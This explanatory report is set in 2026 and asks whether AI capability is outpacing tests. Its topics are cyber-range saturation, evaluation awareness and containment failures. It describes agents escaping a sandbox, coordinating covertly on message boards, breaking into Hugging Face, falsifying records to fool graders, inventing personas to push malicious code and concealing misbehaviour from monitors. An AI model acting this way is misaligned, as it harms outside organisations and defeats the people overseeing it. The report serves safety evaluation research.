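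How quickly tests saturate is better evidence of outpacing than how many have saturated. Every fixed test saturates eventually, so many saturated tests could accumulate even in a field that replaced them promptly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* quotes a warning from the Stanford AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months." Rules that name particular benchmarks are especially vulnerable, because models may saturate those benchmarks before officials can amend the list.

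### The cyber ranges

The AI Security Institute tests models on cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a 32-step attack on a company. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute reported that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

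OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish a range. The institute took this as a sign that the gains were not confined to one family of models, according to dig.watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished 3 of 10 attempts at Cooling Tower, an industrial control system range that every earlier model had failed to complete.

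On 1 December the institute published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (2026). Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy was a hardened network with no deliberately planted way in. Both models compromised it without help in every run they completed, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so, which means the range could still distinguish between strong models until OpenAI's next generation arrived. Zero Energy could then no longer show what the best models were unable to do, eight months after a model first finished the institute's easier range.

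The conditions favoured the models. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them more initial access than the institute intended. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well they would do against a company with an alert security team. It still shows a weakness in the test, because the institute can find the models' limit only by using a range that they fail.

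The institute has also shortened its estimate of the doubling time for cyber capability, from 8 months in November 2025 to 4.7 months by February 2026, according to gentic.news. By the formula, a test with fourfold headroom would then last a little over 9 months instead of 16.

David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, described the same trend to Axios. He said his company's agents had surpassed every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 he considered those benchmarks useless. He sells AI-driven security testing, so he benefits from a shortage of good free tests. But part of his complaint was that the tests were too easy to reveal dangerous capabilities. He thinks the field is a long way from measuring whether a model could do something dangerous in a real environment.

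### Measuring growth without a ceiling

Some researchers have looked for a measure that models can't max out. One candidate is pretraining loss. During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), and its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity, the exponential of loss, expresses the same thing as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing between.

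In November 2026, OpenAI published the loss of 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same sample of its own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If the losses are in natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell about 2% a year before the change and about 14% a year after it. The multiple depends on how one draws the lines, and METR's range is four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

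A simple explanation is that OpenAI was catching up. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the company had failed to scale up pre-training for two years, and that the gains from the delayed research then appeared all at once in a model from about March 2026. If so, the steep line should flatten once the backlog is gone. The earlier data fit this explanation, since *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also reports a suspicion that the sharp bend is a measurement artefact, which he doubts but can't rule out because OpenAI's sample of text was small.

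Loss also doesn't capture gains from post-training, which accounted for most of the large improvement in models between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while loss stayed flat. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) notes that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less markedly. The two companies measured loss on different text, so their loss levels aren't comparable.

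If the fall in loss had raised overall ability in proportion, indices that combine many benchmarks should have started rising faster too. Two such indices, from METR and the research organisation Epoch AI, show no change in trend at that date. In a lightly reviewed note, METR researchers hypothesise that models also differ in how well they use long answers, which could raise benchmark scores while loss stays flat and hide the change. For now, the loss data are good evidence that pre-training sped up at OpenAI but weak evidence that overall capability began improving faster.

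More direct evidence of a faster pace comes from Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR staff with unusual access to the company found that its AI capabilities had improved about twice as fast between October 2025 and October 2026 as in the year before. They used Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index. The published report omits most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the finding on trust. If horizons also began to double in half the time, every test suite would stay useful for half as long.

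### Success in real work

OpenAI's records of its own research indicate much lower ability, though it is rising fast. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that, of the tasks given to OpenAI's agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 23% without help in March and 46% in October. Success varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

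A 46% success rate at that length implies a 50% horizon of a little under three hours, while the best models' horizon on METR's tasks is about a week. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison at 80% success and calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted.

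The comparison is less clear for the growth rate than for the level. If k is 1 in the logistic formula, a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months would mean the horizon doubles about every four and a half months, not far from METR's pace. A different k would give a different doubling time. Staff may also give agents harder work as they come to trust them, which would hide some of the improvement.

The difference in level arises largely because computers can check the answers to METR's older tasks, and companies can train models intensively on such tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on messier tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of employees. METR's November suite includes tasks that call for judgment. In one, models had to design evaluations that METR could use, and METR's staff considered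 none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

This is somewhat reassuring about AI systems taking over research, which needs judgment. It is less reassuring about cyberattacks, because an agent trying to get into a network can usually tell whether it has succeeded.

### What the tests can still do

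Harder tests do appear. METR's judgment tasks still have headroom, although Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, where a year earlier every model was clearly below it. There is headroom in cybersecurity as well. FrontierCyber, from the testing company Irregular, asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives these success rates:

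| FrontierCyber level | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Neither model has solved the Elite level. Results on the other levels are harder to interpret, since GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones. The Irregular staff's sense of difficulty evidently doesn't quite match what is difficult for the model, so models may be closer to solving the Elite level than its name suggests.

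An exhausted test still gives a lower limit. METR's interval for Mythos Preview's time horizon starts at 8.5 hours, so a developer that had promised stronger safeguards for any model with a horizon above 8 hours would have to add them, however uncertain the upper end was. But the developer could no longer use the inability argument, the claim that a model is safe because it can't do the harmful thing. A cautious company can respond by assuming the model can do it and adding safeguards, as three companies did in 2025 when they could not rule out that their models could help with biological weapons.

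Evaluators can also use other evidence. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR looked at other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not far beyond its competitors on software and research tasks. It judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. This judgment was reasonable, but the evidence for it was weaker than a measurement. The scores came from OpenAI, and relying on the trend means assuming that the new model isn't a sudden jump, which is one of the things a test is meant to check. OpenAI also had the right to review the report before publication. METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review, and it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

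METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had detected and shared incidents in which the model misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that the company would also catch something worse. METR said it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to hide its misbehavior.

The remaining substitutes provide even weaker evidence. METR (2026) reviewed several in July. Estimates of how much AI raised researchers' productivity ranged from about twofold, in a METR study, to about fourfold, in Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, and both came with caveats. Anthropic's staff were merging eight times as many lines of code, but that doesn't necessarily mean they were doing more research. In a survey of 18 Anthropic employees for the system card, 4 thought that Mythos Preview could replace an entry-level researcher after three months'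 work on the software around it. It is hard to base a safety threshold on such a small survey of the developer's own staff.

### What would reverse this indicator

For software and cyber tasks, the readings up to December 2026 support the claim that capability is outpacing measurement. Later readings would count against it if, for several releases in a row, the upper end of METR's interval for the strongest model stayed within about three times the lower end, as it did for o3, and the rule for scoring cheating changed the estimate by less than that factor. METR would also need to time people on more of its long tasks, because its published intervals leave out the uncertainty in the human times. If those times are guesses, the interval could be narrow even though the estimate is wrong.

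In cybersecurity, one sign that tests are keeping up with models is a cyber range that stays unsolved for longer than it takes to build its replacement. An unsolved range is evidence of this only if testers gave the models enough time, money and good tools to show what they could do, and the models did not deliberately underperform.

Slower progress would help as much as better tests. If horizons took a year to double instead of 3.6 months, the rise from 16 to 64 hours would take two years, and METR would need tasks less than twice as long as the previous ones in each ten-month cycle.

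## Do test results still predict how models behave in use?

A harder test helps only if the old one was too easy, not if a model behaves differently in tests than in real use. Suppose model A lies in 5% of test conversations and 1% of real ones, while model B lies in 1% of test conversations and 4% of real ones. The test isn't saturated, since it clearly distinguishes the two models, but anyone who relies on it will pick the one that lies more in real use.

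Some reasons for such a mismatch are mundane. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, an OpenAI study by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, points out that safety tests may cover too few of the ways people use a model, and that testers deliberately choose prompts likely to cause trouble. Another reason is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably in a test. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that an aware model might underperform on tests of dangerous skills or act safer than it is. Awareness can also lead to a score that overstates a model's skill. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test of web research and decrypted the answers.

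### How researchers estimate awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model recognizes tests is to ask it. Williams and colleagues showed transcripts of GPT-5.2's work to separate copies of the model and asked whether each transcript came from a test or from ordinary use. They also used software to search GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as intended. A third measure counted any reasoning about graders or oversight, which OpenAI calls metagaming.

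| Measure of GPT-5.2's awareness | Real conversations | Staged tests for scheming |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the model, when asked, calls it a test | 5.4% | 99.99% |
| Written reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | 0.018% | 26.8% |
| Written reasoning mentions graders or oversight | 0.12% | 61.9% |

The same model on the same tests appears aware that it is being tested about a quarter of the time or nearly always, depending on the measure. Asking a model whether it is being tested shows whether it can recognise a test, but not whether it thought so during the task. When asked, models also mistake some real conversations for tests, mostly those in which users were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

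Written reasoning is better evidence of what the model considered at the time, but a model may not write everything down, and people may not understand what it does write. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) reports that the company's o3 model came to use ordinary words in unexpected senses when reasoning about oversight. Researchers noticed this only after reading extensively by hand. Training can also change what a model writes. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, Anthropic accidentally trained two models, Mythos and Opus 4.7, in a way that may have taught them to write reasoning that looks good to a monitor.

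Researchers can also look inside the model for patterns of activity that accompany the idea of a test. This can reveal that the model recognizes a test even when it never writes that down, but researchers have to interpret the patterns and may read too much into them.

None of these methods shows whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour. To find out, researchers need to run the same task twice, changing only a cue that it is a test. This comparison can mislead too, because the cue may also change what the model infers about the user's request.

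### Readings from 2026

In the highest recent result, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model can consider this possibility and still think it unlikely, so the figure doesn't show how often Mythos 5.2 was sure it was in a test or acted differently.

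Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43%, but it measures something narrower. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), an investigator examined the model's internal activity during each audit conversation, and a judge model then scored it from 1 to 10. The 43% is the share of conversations that scored 6 or more, meaning the activity connected awareness of a test to a specific choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

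Other evidence also suggests that models increasingly recognise tests. During part of o3's training, before any safety training, the share of alignment tests in which its reasoning mentioned being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American models within months. In December, OpenAI said that its newer models could often tell when they were being tested (AIAIAI.FYI, *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers*, 2026). A model that notices a test may give the answers evaluators expect, so OpenAI also monitors models during training and internal use, and runs auditing agents that look for misbehaviour.

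Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned alignment evaluations in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to the news site Forkast. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests, or it may only have written about them less. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes.

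AISI's concern extends beyond awareness. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) find that many of the properties oversight relies on are weakening, some faster than the researchers expected.

### Does awareness change behaviour?

A model can recognise every test and still behave as it would in use. cheema calls this evaluation invariance, and Anthropic asks for it in the document that sets out how Claude should behave. If models had it, their growing awareness of being tested would do no harm. cheema complains that Anthropic says little in its report on Mythos 5.2 about how much this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

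Some experiments have found that awareness of being tested makes models behave better. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk, describes how Apollo Research edited o3's written reasoning. The model took more covert actions when the researchers removed passages about being in a test, and fewer when they inserted such passages. Anthropic got a similar result by suppressing an internal signal of test awareness in one of its models. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes the company's finding that misbehaviour rose moderately. Suppressing random signals had a much smaller effect, so it is less likely that the model misbehaved merely because the researchers had disrupted it.

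Tests can also make models look more dangerous than they are in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed its performance substantially, for the better if the stated purpose was correct and for the worse if it was wrong. For example, a model that mistakes a test of caution for a test of persistence might ignore a warning to finish the task.

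This may explain an apparently contrary result. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Claude models on a honeypot, a staged opportunity to misbehave, with and without an opening line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. It told the models both that they were in a benchmark and what the benchmark measured, so it resembles OpenAI's second intervention more than its first. peralice spent only a couple of days on the work, calls it very tentative, and chose the line because it had seemed the most revealing in earlier tests. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed grader.

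Models' written reasoning is a poor guide to these effects. *Eval-related prompt cues predicted refusal shifts* analyzed 32,000 runs with six models and found that the wording of the prompt predicted changes in refusal rates more reliably than mentions of a test in the models' reasoning did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that counting such mentions can miss part of the effect.

A model's belief that its setting is simulated doesn't excuse what it does there. In the AISI cyber tests that affected real people, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the tests in simulation for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). The model often gave invalid reasons for thinking that its targets were simulated, and often attacked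 even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the setting a simulation. However, the 25 experts interviewed for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* were divided over whether honeypot tests give meaningful evidence.

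### When misbehaviour becomes rarer

If awareness of being tested can make models behave better, a fall in misbehaviour is hard to interpret. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to conceal misbehaviour in some incidents, and it reasoned about its test environment. METR was somewhat reassured by the open misbehaviour that OpenAI caught, but partly for these reasons, it might worry more about a later model that misbehaved much less.

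A worked example shows that evidence could refute this claim. Suppose there is a 40% chance that the next model has really improved, a 40% chance that it is unchanged and a 20% chance that it has learned to hide its misbehaviour. The chance of a sharp fall in detected misbehaviour is 80% if the model has improved or is hiding its misbehaviour, and 5% if it is unchanged.

| | Before the results | After a sharp fall | After no sharp fall |
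|---|---|---|---|
| The model has improved | 40% | 64% | 16% |
| The model is unchanged | 40% | 4% | 76% |
| The model is hiding misbehaviour | 20% | 32% | 8% |

A sharp fall in observed misbehaviour makes it more likely that models are hiding it, and the absence of a sharp fall makes this less likely, so evidence can strengthen or weaken METR's worry. But a sharp fall also makes real improvement more likely, and improvement remains twice as likely as hiding. The argument would become unfalsifiable only if someone treated frequent misbehaviour as proof that safeguards were failing and rare misbehaviour as proof that models were hiding it.

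METR's reassurance is also limited, because the number of detected incidents doesn't show what share monitoring caught. If monitoring detects a hundred incidents, it works at least some of the time, but the total could be 110 or 10,000. Developers can estimate the share they miss by having one team train a known flaw into a copy of a model and measuring how often another team finds it.

Telling whether a model has improved or is hiding misbehaviour requires evidence that would differ between the two cases. One option is to suppress the model's internal signal of test awareness, as Anthropic did, and see whether it still behaves well. If a model that had really improved would do so 80% of the time, and one that was hiding misbehaviour 20% of the time, then good behaviour would raise the odds of real improvement from 2:1 to 8:1. Another option is to check whether misbehaviour has also fallen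 in real use, where models have less reason to suspect a test.

On a test that tempted OpenAI's o3 to falsify logs, further training cut misbehaviour from 95.2% to 0.7% and reasoning about oversight from 54.9% to 2.7%. OpenAI couldn't yet tell whether o3 had adopted better motives or stopped writing about oversight. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports a similar case, in which Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of better training or because they were aware of the test.

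### Tests built from real use

One approach is to build tests from real conversations. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an existing ChatGPT model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They used the rate of misbehaviour in these replies to forecast the new model's rate after release. GPT-5.2 judged only 5.1% of the rebuilt conversations to be tests, almost the same share as for real conversations.

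The forecasts were useful but uneven. Among types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases. Tests made from prompts that had previously caused trouble did so in 7. For GPT-5.4, though, the method was no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. Its worst error was in predicting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

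Rare disasters are even harder to predict. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has less than a 10% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would take about 30 million. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about ten such failures daily. Agents are also hard to test because their actions depend on files and websites that testers must imitate. OpenAI had another model simulate the agent's tools in coding tasks, and a detector could not distinguish the simulated runs from real ones. This shows that the simulation was realistic, but not that it can predict rare failures.

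Outsiders can study real use directly if someone shares the records. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed 8,600 coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. In a public collection, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9% of sessions and seriously oversold their results in 1.8%. In Transluce's own sessions, the rates were 0.0% and 0.1%. The two groups of users differ so much that no single rate can represent real use, and a change over time means little unless the users and tasks stay similar. Data from public use also become available only after a model is released.

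Evaluators who work inside a company can examine models earlier in development. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which happened much earlier in development. Apollo wants the employee-level access that Amodei proposed for outside evaluators, and it has an interest in the matter because it has been working to become one of those evaluators. METR provides independent support, saying that checking whether a model has learned to avoid detection requires deep access to a company's internal systems. Companies still decide whether to grant such access. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

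There is good evidence that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, but the evidence that tests are getting worse at predicting behaviour is mixed. Embedded evaluators could settle this by publishing forecasts of misbehaviour before each release and comparing them with what models do in real use. If the forecasts understated misbehaviour by more with each new model, evaluation would be falling behind. If they stayed accurate over several releases, including for agents, models' growing ability to recognise tests would matter much less.

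## Do the near misses of 2026 show that containment is failing?

A model that behaves worse than its tests predict can do little damage as long as containment holds. In 2026 containment failed at several companies and at one government institute. The largest known failure was at OpenAI, whose agents left a test environment in July and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

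### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it intended to isolate each agent from the others and from the internet. Each agent had to break into a target program through one particular flaw. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) cites an estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be broken into that way. The three investigators, two from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had an impossible task.

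According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble had started two months earlier, on 8 May, when an agent in training needed files it couldn't reach and tried and failed to get out of its environment. Within days other agents were leaving notes for one another in an internal service that supplied them with software, and by 26 May some had reached the internet. In late June, agents in an ExploitGym run took administrator control of the service. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the staff on call decided not to stop the run, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). On 4 July the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By the next evening agents had used a different method to build a new message board.

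Roughly 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents in the new runs used this board, and they sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 95% of these agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to persist and to work with other agents, and had never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. One agent became an organiser and handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active.

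The agents wrongly believed that an automated grader would check the record of their work for cheating, so they wanted to learn how to fool it. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to look for clues about the grader. They acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task.

Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran code on 41 of the production server workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, and took full control of at least one machine. They downloaded four private code repositories, credentials and a limited amount of internal data. They also used an account at a second company and broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud platform Modal. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

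Hugging Face was the first to announce the breach, on 16 July. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected its data. On 19 July, while agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems, an alert led staff to the evaluation. They connected the evaluation to the Hugging Face breach on 20 July and told the public the next day.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents together achieved things that even long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have achieved alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, but the falsifications the investigators found were small tests aimed at the grader, not at human overseers.

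The investigation had a narrow scope. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at 7 to 13 July, and the agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and repairs. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. The investigators spent six days on site and couldn't run the main model themselves. There was so much material that they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of it. Their findings are good evidence of what the agents did that week in July, but they provide almost no evidence about whether OpenAI can now contain such agents.

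OpenAI described the incident as the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation. It admitted that some signals could have prompted an earlier response, and concluded that developers should never assume any single control is fully robust. It also argued that the guardrails on its released products would have recognised the attack as unsafe.

In September, Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had traced OpenAI's agents to 12 more websites. Between May and July, agents had made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki built by a high school teacher, leaving links to help one another. On simple text-sharing sites, they had exchanged more than 100 messages about a task on cancer statistics in Iowa.

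### Intrusions in Anthropic's old logs

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The review found three incidents across six runs. In each, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

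In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. The model took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In every run it recognised that the company was real and carried on. In the second incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company. The model then used stolen credentials to enter that company's other systems. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the company was real. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

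Anthropic first judged these cases to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that they were offline. In a later, fuller assessment, it took a harsher view and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. When researchers edited the Mythos 5 transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, the model was more likely to mention possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

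Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in logs that its first search had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task.

### An incident with the internet switched on

According to the AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), seven models made 122 attempts at a cyber challenge in July, and in 10 of those attempts agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Staff had deliberately given the agents internet access, so no agent had to escape containment.

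In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer into accepting the code, and when someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. The agent also left accounts and instructions online, which later agents found and used.

On 28 July the AI Security Institute's security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system, and within an hour staff had ended every run. They found no resulting harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Faults in the setup had led some agents to conclude that the challenge had no legitimate solution. But agents also went beyond their task in runs where they had everything they needed, so the faults can't be the whole explanation. The institute resumed most of its testing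 after repairs that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre supported.

Scientific American reports a similar accident at Meta, where a testing error gave a model internet access and the model then exploited a flaw at another company. Ciaran Martin, the founding chief executive of the National Cyber Security Centre, objects in the same article to grouping the cases together. OpenAI's agents found a way out, Anthropic and Meta left a connection open by accident, and the institute opened one deliberately. Martin says the common failure was that "they weren't being monitored."

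### Turning the counts into rates

Anthropic's first review found three incidents in 141,006 runs, or 2.1 per 100,000. With so few events, chance could have made the count much higher or lower. If incidents happen independently and at a steady rate, their count follows a Poisson distribution. A count of three then gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 8.77 expected incidents, or about 0.4 to 6.2 per 100,000 runs.

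A rate this low still produces many incidents if there are enough runs. The chance of at least one is:

1 − e^(−rate × number of runs)

| Comparable runs | Expected incidents | Range | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.004 to 0.06 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 2.1 | 0.4 to 6.2 | 88% |
| 10 million | 213 | 44 to 622 | almost 100% |

The incidents occurred in cyber tests where a model was told to attack something and ran without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its released models, so ten million ordinary conversations would produce far fewer incidents, if any.

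Even for cyber tests the interval is probably too narrow, because the incidents weren't independent. All four known cases happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore attributes them to a problem in the evaluation supply chain rather than to four separate model failures. If a single misunderstanding with that partner caused all three incidents in the first review, they count as one failure, and the estimate would be 0.7 per 100,000, with an interval from 0.02 to 4.

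The choice of exposure makes an even bigger difference. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, many of them unrelated to cybersecurity, and found no other case as severe.

| Group | Events | Exposure | Events per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, wide search | 4 incidents | about 481 million transcripts | 0.0008 |
| Anthropic, first review | 3 incidents | 141,006 runs | 2.1 |
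| AISI, all seven models | 10 runs | 122 runs | 8,200 |
| AISI, Mythos 5 only | 9 runs | 43 runs | 20,900 |
| OpenAI, agents on the message board as the attack spread | over 90% joined | 533 agents | over 90,000 |

These rates differ so much mainly because the agents had different opportunities. In most of Anthropic's 481 million transcripts, the model had no way to attack a real company. Every agent at the institute had internet access and a difficult task. The OpenAI agents in the last row had found hundreds of other agents already attacking Hugging Face.

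Runs also differ in length. Each of the seven runs behind Anthropic's four incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. Counting incidents per hour would correct for this, but agents that could reach the internet would still need a separate rate from agents that couldn't.

The institute's figures allow the best comparison between models because all of them faced the same challenge. Mythos 5 went beyond its task in nine of its runs (21%, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 36%). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35 runs, and the other five models in none of their 44. If Mythos 5 and those five models were equally likely to go beyond their task, and the runs were independent, the chance that all nine cases would come from Mythos 5 would be only about 1 in 900. But some agents reused what an earlier one had left behind, so the runs weren't fully independent and the evidence is weaker than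 1 in 900 would be.

### Openings and temptation

An incident needs two things, a way to reach outsiders and an agent that takes it:

incident rate = share of runs with an opening × chance that the agent uses the opening

Anthropic rebuilt one of its incidents as a simulation, which roughly measured how often its models act harmfully when they have the opportunity. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The low rate of incidents in Anthropic's logs therefore seems to be due more to the models rarely having an opportunity than to their behaving well when they did.

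Suppose one run in 10,000 has an opening. If 80% of openings led to incidents, there would be 8 incidents per 100,000 runs, and if 30% did, there would be 3. That improvement would be lost if openings became about 2.7 times as common, which might happen because companies are giving agents more tools and longer tasks. More capable agents may also create openings where engineers left none, as OpenAI's did.

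### What an incident total counts

A total number of near misses means little unless readers know what was counted. The attack on Hugging Face can be counted as one incident, 700 agents, or more than 70,000 messages and files, and the institute's case as one incident, 10 runs, or 19 actions. A total in the tens of thousands could therefore come from one bad week at one company or from many trivial events.

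Automated searches also flag many more transcripts than turn out to contain serious incidents. The first pass of Anthropic's wide search marked 9.2 million transcripts for closer review because they showed signs of internet access, and only four serious incidents remained at the end.

Many recorded cases come from stress tests, in which researchers tempt a model to misbehave. The UK AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust, more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These results are evidence of what agents might do given the opportunity. No outsider was at risk in the simulations, so they shouldn't be counted with the attack on Hugging Face.

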